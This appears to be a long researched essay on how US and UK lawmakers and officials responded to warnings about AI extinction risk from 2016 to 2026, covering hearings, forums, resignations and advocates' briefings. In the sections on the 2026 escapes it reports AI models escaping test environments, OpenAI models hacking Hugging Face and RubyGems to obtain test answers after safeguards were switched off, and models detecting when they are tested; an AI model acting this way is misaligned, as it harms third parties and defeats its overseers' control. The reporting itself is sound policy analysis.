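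Doocy then cited an expert from MIRI, Yudkowsky, who had just written in *Time* that the likely result of building superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". According to the official White House transcript, Doocy asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She answered that there was a comprehensive process, a phrase she used five times. When Doocy asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", and called Doocy's account of the risks dramatic. The transcript marks laughter in the room four times. The next reporter, who asked about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic".

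People in the room laughed when Doocy raised extinction, but not when he asked about the letter's milder warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". He delivered the extinction line as a joke, and they may have laughed at his deadpan rather than at Yudkowsky. Most of them were reporters, so their laughter is weak evidence of what officials thought. Jean-Pierre had no announcement to make and used a stock phrase, as press secretaries do with many subjects. She never said whether the administration thought the extinction claim was true or false.

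### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

Seven weeks later, on 16 May, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said AI's advances were "no longer fantasies of science fiction", but the dangers he listed were disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment, fraud and deepfakes, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and left the question open.

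During the questioning, Blumenthal read out a sentence Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. He said that the industry could do significant harm to the world and that the technology could "go quite wrong" only after Marcus pointed out that he still hadn't named his worst fear. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) took its headline from that remark. There is no clearer case in the record of an official replacing extinction with a more familiar concern, and Altman went along with it at first.

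The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear Amodei, Bengio and Russell, two months after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the extinction statement. Blumenthal now treated the subject differently. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he says that people are gripped by "the science fiction image" of an AI out of control and copying itself. He then told the witnesses that their testimony, which he found objective and based on facts, reinforced the fear. He spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and of a device that would resist being turned off. He wanted licences for high-risk development, outside audits and a new agency to research countermeasures.

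Blumenthal had taken up the danger, although he still counted job losses among the worst nightmares. The two senators who spoke after him had other concerns. Hawley's priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and for him the "true nightmare" was a few corporations controlling AI. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was most interested in fake election advertisements.

The witnesses also emphasized different dangers. Russell asked how people could keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation* (2023). Amodei covered threats from autonomous AI in his written testimony but spent his opening statement on the misuse of biology, because he thought that risk was both imminent and severe. A lab executive who believed in the longer-term danger thus directed senators towards a security problem. He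 may well have been right about which risk would arrive first, but a senator who listened only to his opening statement could have concluded that the main danger of advanced AI was its use by terrorists.

In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended senators and witnesses for their "substantive discussion of existential risks". Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing law the following month.

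### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. In the autumn of 2023 he held nine AI Insight Forums, closed-door sessions where senators listened to invited guests. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Google's Sundar Pichai came to the first, on 13 September. Musk said the meeting might prove "very important for the future of civilization", Fortune (2023) reported. The technology leaders all agreed that the government had to intervene but mostly disagreed on how, according to the Benton Institute's *Tech leaders including Musk, Zuckerberg call for government action on AI*.

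On 6 December, six and a half years after Musk spoke to the governors, the Senate's leader devoted the eighth forum to the risk of extinction. Its title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer's guests included Bengio, Russell and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and two well-known sceptics, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the venture capitalist Martin Casado.

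Little of it appeared in the policy roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found that the roadmap and its supporting material touched on existential risk just once. In that passage, the senators noted that some participants in one session were "quite concerned about the possibilities for AI systems to cause severe harm", and that others were more optimistic. They left legislation to the usual committees. The senators were postponing action again, with less excuse than in 2016 because they had now heard the case in detail. They could fairly say, though, that the experts they had heard disagreed. Montgomery had told one of Schumer's sessions that she didn't think AI was an existential risk and that the country didn't need licences.

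Some members of Congress wanted more. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney didn't expect a law that year, saying "we move as slow as molasses". Recasting the danger as a weapons problem has a practical advantage, because an agency set up to test models for weapons knowledge could later test for other things. But testing whether a model can help someone make a virus won't show whether it would resist being switched off.

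Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, told Roll Call that he remained concerned about existential risk. He and a colleague had managed to get a provision into a House defence bill requiring a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. On harder problems, such as chatbots that explain how to build a biological weapon, he said he and his colleagues were "still gathering data".

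### Opportunity, China and the "doomers", 2025–2026

Vice President JD Vance changed the administration's tone at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. The first summit in the series had been called the AI Safety Summit, but Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also suggested that governments should ask who would benefit when large established companies asked for safety rules. He argued that worrying would mean missing opportunities, without trying to show that AI couldn't escape control, so his speech is closer to Ducey's objection than to the laughter of 2023.

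Three months later Altman was back in the Senate, at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach. In *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, Lima-Strong (2025) called this a notable shift for some of them. Afterwards Cruz said a Chinese victory in the AI race would be "catastrophic", as Fox Business reported in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. He was calmer about job losses, and compared AI to the arrival of the car.

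In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. David Sacks, the venture capitalist in charge of AI policy under President Trump, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete reported both remarks, along with replies from advocates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, called the statements "deranged and/or dishonest". Russell replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

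Sacks and Krishnan had a point about timing, since most of the advocates Obsolete interviewed said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. But a disappointing product can't disprove a forecast about the following several years, and it has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence once somebody built one. Obama's advisers had at least kept some research going when their estimate was "decades away", while Krishnan used a delay of uncertain length to call the whole discussion harmful.

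His confidence soon looked misplaced. In July 2026, the month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Two years earlier, Lieu had still been gathering data. Both legislators were now treating loss of control as a real danger that could arise before the 2040s.

### Private views and staff work

A public statement is weak evidence of what an official believes. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, suspected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that the people who wrote the Obama report knew they were understating AI's importance and wanted to avoid alarming the public. He offered no document or interview to support this. It is just as possible that they meant what they wrote, or that the text was what a committee drawn from more than a dozen departments could agree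 on.

Aides find witnesses, read submissions and draft opening statements for hearings, so Blumenthal's change of emphasis between May and July might have begun with him, a member of his staff, or someone who had briefed them both. The official record rarely shows which. In May Blumenthal entered into the record a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute and a report of more than 1,200 pages from another group. The printed volume doesn't show whether any senator read either one.

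Press offices also choose which parts of a hearing to emphasize. After the May hearing, Sen. Josh Hawley's office published *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), with election integrity and company liability in the headline. Hawley may have cared most about those issues, or his staff may have thought Missouri voters did.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns legislators who said nothing. The record lists thirteen senators at the May hearing and five in July, when Blumenthal remarked that many members were still flying back to Washington. A senator could stay away because he thought the subject absurd, or because he found it frightening but saw no electoral benefit in it, without having to give a reason.

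## The warnings of September 2026 and the response in Washington

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people in the industry "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Advocates had been saying much the same for years, and officials had mostly joked about it or put off dealing with it. Now lab employees were saying it too, and AI systems had recently broken out of test environments and attacked real companies. Within three days dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, and within a week the president had called the idea a hoax.

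### The escapes

In April Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped from an isolated test computer. One of its researchers was having lunch in a park when he or she learned of the escape from an email the model had sent, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. But the researcher had urged the model to try to escape and to send a message if it succeeded, according to Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The model did both, and then took "additional, more concerning actions" to gain broad access to the internet.

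The more serious case became public in stages. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems and moved through them over a weekend. The attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with the models offered to the public. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police but did not know whose AI was responsible. One reader commented under the announcement that this was "literally the plot of terminator 2".

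On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down an internal AI system after realising that the system had escaped its test environment. A day later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test.

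OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone. Booth reports that the relevant laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The public therefore learns about escapes mainly when a company or a victim chooses to speak. According to *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported this only on 11 September.

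The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for one step in the extinction argument, that a capable system may break rules to reach a goal somebody has given it. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will develop their own aims, because the models were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. Some experts thought the main lesson was about careless engineering. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed, and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Mark MacCarthy, a technology-policy scholar at Georgetown University, told The National that "careless and negligent" testing, not improvements in AI's abilities, had caused the trouble.

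MacCarthy's contrast seems too sharp. A weaker model would probably have stayed inside the same poorly secured environment, so the carelessness mattered because the models were capable enough to exploit it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reached the same conclusion as the advocates: if developers can't contain today's models, they should expect more trouble with much more powerful ones.

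### A resignation and two replies

Coxon, who was little known, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. In his resignation thread he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He also wrote that he heard executives express fear in private but soften their language for the press.

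The replies from people still employed at Anthropic probably mattered as much as the thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Samuel Marks, another research lead, agreed in a personal capacity and wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that when CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger said that present models posed little risk.

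Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, because the current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He feared what a system might do if it improved itself faster than people could supervise it.

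These statements are strong evidence that some people building AI sincerely fear it. Hubinger said publicly that his own employer had no plan for the problem, which is hard to explain as marketing. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from promoting the company, although he still held equity in OpenAI. The statements are weaker evidence about how many employees agree. Marks cited no survey for his remark about seniority, and unworried employees had less reason to post.

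Lab employees see models weeks before the public does, which gives them an advantage in judging how fast AI is improving. But their estimates of the risk of human extinction are still guesses, like everyone else's.

When interviewers raised the science-fiction objection, Coxon largely accepted the comparison. In an NPR interview published as WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he said that his account of a system that could hack any device and control every robot "sounds very much like science fiction". He argued that even a tiny chance of such a system going rogue was unacceptable because it could dominate people completely. He told Mills that models detecting when researchers were testing them had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact" of the work. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough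 to kill us"* (2026), he says that developments don't look very different from *The Terminator*. He also compared the race between the labs to *The Lord of the Rings*, saying that each company takes the ring of power because it doesn't trust anyone else with it.

Earlier advocates had usually tried to distance their warnings from Hollywood films. Coxon instead pointed to the Hugging Face attack as "concrete proof" that AI could go rogue of its own accord. That overstates what happened, because OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test. The worrying part is that the models chose a real company as their target without being told to.

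### Calls for action, and four days to act

The first political responses came within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Ted Cruz, who had asked witnesses in 2016 when Skynet would go online, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that most of those calling for action were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans.

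Members of Congress wanted different things. Ted Lieu renewed his push for a kill switch, while his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, which Lieu had also pitched privately to his party's leaders. Ted Cruz was already negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune. Josh Hawley, who said in 2023 that his "true nightmare" was a few corporations controlling AI, opened an investigation into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack and sent Sam Altman 16 questions.

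Some of the response, such as posts on X, committed legislators to very little. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use part of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority.

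Solender also spoke to the top Democrat on a committee, who said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said people who arrived with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. But the lawmaker supported a select committee, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to study AI in depth when another panel could do it for them.

This is only one person's view, but the remark is more useful than most public statements because the lawmaker spoke anonymously and had no audience to please. If the view is common, advocates who believe that extinction is likely must either say so and lose some listeners or understate what they think. The lawmaker also seems to have judged the prediction by how extreme it was, without planning to look closely at the reasons for it.

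Other legislators were more skeptical of Congress than of the danger, and such skepticism may keep a legislator from acting on a risk he takes seriously. In ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed what his colleagues had failed to do, including passing a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" In the same article, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment".

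Johnson had another reason for holding back. Common Dreams reports that he told CNN on 13 September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing frontier AI, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies. He later warned that lawmakers tend to respond with too many rules, which could make the country lose its lead. Lieu replied that on this reasoning Congress could never have passed laws about medicine, energy or aeroplanes.

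Johnson was right that few legislators understand how to train a frontier model. But legislators who deferred to the industry's expertise that week would have had reason to regulate more, because Dario Amodei had just published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. Legislators also don't need to know how to build a system before they require its makers to submit to an inspection.

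### From fiction to hoax

On Monday 14 September President Trump posted six times on social media about AI. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX", and said a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He compared the warnings to the investigation into Russian interference and to his two impeachments. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at a technology conference. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

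Trump's allies had already been dismissing such warnings. David Sacks had said a year earlier that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong, and he now described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that after Coxon's thread spread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

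The accusation changed from science fiction, which implies that the speaker is naive, to hoax, which implies that the speaker is lying. The change probably has something to do with who was speaking and what had happened. Critics could not easily tell the head of alignment at a leading lab that he didn't understand AI, or claim that AI systems escape only in films when some had escaped two months earlier, but they could still question the speakers' honesty.

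Some critics still dismissed the warnings as fiction. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that Trump mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Coxon had listed control of every robot among the powers a future system might have, alongside hacking and biological research, so Trump was exaggerating one part of the warning. Suspicion of motives was not new, since JD Vance had suggested in 2025 that large companies might want safety rules for their own benefit. No one has counted how often officials used each argument over the years. The shift is clear in what the most prominent critics said, but may be weaker among others.

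There was some coordination. Coxon says that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Those people, including researchers at nonprofits with funders connected to effective altruism, quickly amplified what he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Campaigners of every kind coordinate this way, and it doesn't show that anyone invented the fear. The conspiracy theory is also hard to disprove, because its believers can count every further insider who agrees with Coxon as another member of the plot.

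Trump acknowledged some dangers. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, but gave no details. By the end of the month, he had signed a voluntary accord with AI companies.

### Who gains from the warning

Critics on the right and left suspected that the companies wanted to make money. Neil Chilson, who was chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission in Trump's first term, wrote that the telephone company AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and got a government-enforced monopoly for 70 years. Critics have often made this regulatory-capture argument against Anthropic. MacCarthy, who has studied antitrust policy for decades, thought the comparison with AT&T was inaccurate.

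On the left, Wimbish and Dayen called the mood in Congress "mass panic". They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI, which were spending investors' money fast, might want a slowdown for financial reasons. They also suggested that Amodei's proposal for the biggest firms to coordinate would amount to a cartel. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, said that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires". But Greer conceded that their warnings deserved attention, and objected only to letting them write the rules.

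Trump's version of the suspicion contradicts Chilson's. In The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump asks when the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Chilson feared that regulation would make the same companies rich. The effect depends on the bill, since strict rules might bankrupt the companies and weak ones might enrich them, but most of the critics were arguing before they had a bill to read.

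Opponents of regulation have financial interests too, so if such an interest were enough to discredit a view about AI, it would discredit nearly everyone quoted that week. Chipmakers may sell fewer chips if the labs slow down, and share prices fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay. Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, and he has accused worried people of having a "God complex". Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies.

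On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. ABC News listed Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the speakers. Greg Casar told the audience that the country needed to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, talked about unemployment, the dignity of work and God's grant of dominion over the planet. The event suggested that distrust of the AI industry crossed party lines. But Roy could support limits on AI without accepting any of the advocates' argument about loss of control, so the event was poor evidence that both parties shared the belief that AI could cause extinction.

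### Why this warning spread

Coxon's claim was no more alarming than what MIRI had been saying for years, but circumstances had changed since officials first laughed at such warnings. Lab employees were now giving them, AI systems had attacked real companies, the story had reached an enormous audience, and an election was close.

| Episode | Who gave the warning | Recent AI attack on a real company | Time to next federal election | Response in Washington |
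|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Scientists, technologists and a nonprofit | No | 19 months | Laughter at a White House briefing |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Scientists and lab chiefs | No | 17 months | Senate hearing, then a licensing proposal |
| Hugging Face disclosures, July 2026 | The two companies involved | Yes | 15 weeks | Kill Switch Act |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Former and current lab employees | Yes | 8 weeks | Dozens of calls for action, and a "hoax" charge |

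The most useful comparison is between the two episodes of 2026. In July the attack was recent and the election was already near, but Congress stayed fairly calm, which suggests the incident and the election weren't enough by themselves to alarm it. Warnings from insiders weren't enough either. Nearly 1,400 AI company employees had signed an open letter in July urging the government to regulate and slow the technology, but it had far less effect. Other researchers had also resigned over safety in earlier years.

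The effect of attention is hard to separate from the other causes. Coxon's thread had 142 million views within about a day and a half, but it might have drawn little notice if Hubinger hadn't endorsed it or if readers hadn't already heard about Hugging Face. The political response also added to the attention, since each senator who commented gave journalists another story. Some of the alarm may have been building anyway, because OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings only days before, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Luck also plays a large part in what spreads on social media.

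All four circumstances were present at once, so nobody can tell what would have happened if one had been missing. The same resignation in 2025, before the attacks, would have been a useful comparison, and so would the same attacks followed by a warning from a nonprofit.

The participants' explanations differ. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), people familiar with the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for their bill. Hawley's letter to Altman was about the Hugging Face attack and other models "going rogue". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who wanted a select committee, said that AI was consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, when he talked to voters at home. Each may be right about his or her own reasons, although a politician eight weeks from an election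 has an incentive to cite voters' concerns whatever the actual reason.

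## What happened when advocates briefed lawmakers

Several advocates have described their private meetings with lawmakers and aides, where politicians have less reason to perform than they do in front of reporters and voters. Most of the lawmakers and aides in these accounts were polite, busy and poorly informed about AI, and they did not laugh at the idea of extinction. But the advocates were describing their own work, and they could only describe people who had agreed to see them.

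### Congressional staff in 2023

Akash Wasil, who was working at the Center for AI Safety, went to Washington in May 2023 and had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff over two months. He described the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath on the forum LessWrong. Before going, he had asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. Most had never spoken to a congressional office, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

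Wasil got his meetings by sending a short email to staff who handled technology policy. He mostly met with junior aides and a few legislative directors. He would introduce the center, mention its extinction statement after its release, outline some ideas for regulating advanced AI, and wait for questions. People asked him what a large language model was, how many companies built the most advanced systems, and how the country could regulate them without losing to China.

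Wasil had thought someone might answer, "ha! Extinction risks? That sounds like sci-fi." Instead, staff told him they had a hundred other priorities and badly wanted someone to explain AI to them. Some said they were already worried about AIs like Skynet. Few planned to act, and many were just glad somebody else was working on the problem. About a tenth of the offices were considering a bill on AI. Wasil counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance legislation.

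This is weaker evidence about ridicule than it appears, because Wasil rarely emphasised loss of control or superintelligence. He included them in a longer list of threats and presented his subject as "global security risks". An aide who accepted that phrase might have reacted differently to the claim that AI could kill everyone. Wasil later thought he should have stressed loss of control and superintelligence more. He also found that the culture among Washington's AI safety advocates discouraged him and his peers from saying directly what they believed.

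### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI used a blunter message. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes its meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, in roughly equal shares. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so García Martínez wrote to people cold and followed up persistently. Two staff members usually led each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes.

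She began by handing parliamentarians the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the names, because she thought a stranger from a campaign group lacked the authority to assert that AI could cause extinction. Some said, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Then she explained how engineers train AI systems, described experiments in which models had schemed against their developers, and pointed out that bridges, medicines and aircraft have to pass safety tests before the public uses them. She also asked each parliamentarian to support ControlAI's campaign publicly.

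She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone had time to study the subject. Parliamentarians and staff liked having a place to ask "silly questions", which suggests some were embarrassed by how little they knew.

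The objections she lists are mostly ones that a newcomer to the subject might raise:

- Technology executives talk about extinction to attract investment. García Martínez answered that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton gave the same warning, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.
- Present AI is unimpressive. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"
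- Regulation is hopeless. If governments can't get videos of suicides taken off the internet, some asked, how could they manage something this powerful?
- Companies will restrain themselves. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a system that posed unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for!"
- An AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme.

The joke about chicken recipes is the closest thing to ridicule here, and it mocked the chatbot. The remark about boards is more revealing because the parliamentarian had listened to the argument and rejected it over a belief about how companies work, which no explanation of neural networks would change. García Martínez suggests asking such people whether boards always prevent harm. That would establish that a board can fail, but not that an AI company's board would.

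Some people feared looking foolish, or at least expected their colleagues to. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to staffers and MPs, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But about one in three of the lawmakers briefed in the first period signed it.

Support then grew faster, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. She found the first ten signatures the hardest to get, because early supporters saw more risk in taking a position and couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. The number of signatures rose steadily to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters introduced her to others, and each new signature took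 less work.

A parliamentarian can sign the statement without personally fearing extinction, because its first sentence only reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction. Signers do endorse the next part, which is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also call on the UK to keep its earlier promise of binding regulation. The statement doesn't mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

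### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

Two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group, assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one of them posts as lgonza. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings and with about three full-time staff working on UK parliamentarians. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. They ranked ControlAI at or near the top for recruitment speed in a comparison that included eight other UK campaigns, and recommended giving ControlAI more money.

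This is hardly an outside assessment. Torchbearer collaborates with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The two assessors disclose all of this and invite criticism.

Their ranking depends partly on whom they count. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Counting only MPs gives a different picture:

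| Campaign | What it wanted | MPs who backed it | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

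On this measure ControlAI was as fast as Zero Hour and well behind the other two. The assessors argue, in effect, that ControlAI had the harder task. Polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. The Big Ask mobilised around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, who only had to sign a parliamentary motion to support it. By contrast, almost nobody in British politics had been discussing superintelligence. These differences are real and make the result respectable for a team of three, but no one can say how many more signatures a year ControlAI would have gained with an easier task.

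ControlAI also mostly met backbenchers, while companies met the people who write policy. The assessors found 314 AI-related meetings between industry and ministers at the UK's technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and none between those ministers and ControlAI. The campaign's supporters have since taken part in debates and proposed an amendment, but backbenchers' signatures do not commit ministers to act.

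### Lawmakers' questions in September 2026

Nate Soares of MIRI, co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had long struggled to get lawmakers' attention. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to meet one representative. His account of the visit appears in an *Intelligencer* article by Matt Stieb, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. More members kept stopping in, so the group took a conference room and left the door open. About six members came through, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" They seemed to Soares to be asking these questions for the first time.

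Other briefings followed. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced a one-hour briefing on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, open to senators of both parties. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley heard from Kokotajlo (2026), who published his remarks as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, and from the heads of METR and Apollo Research. An observer who posts as Tenobrus watched the hearing and thought most of the senators understood terms such as "misalignment" and already knew details of the Hugging Face attack. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. Tenobrus noted that the senators took the danger seriously, though not necessarily as a risk of extinction.

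Soares's story is one man's recollection of one afternoon, and it involves about six members, roughly 1% of Congress. But it fits what Wasil found three years earlier, that people in Congress had basic questions and were willing to ask them. The subject seemed more urgent by 2026, when members walked into somebody else's meeting. In 2023, Wasil had to explain why it deserved an aide's attention.

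### An experiment with state legislators

None of these advocates had a comparison group. To learn whether a message works, a researcher has to randomly assign different messages to similar people and compare what they do. Schiff and Schiff (2023) did this with AI policy in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the US. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

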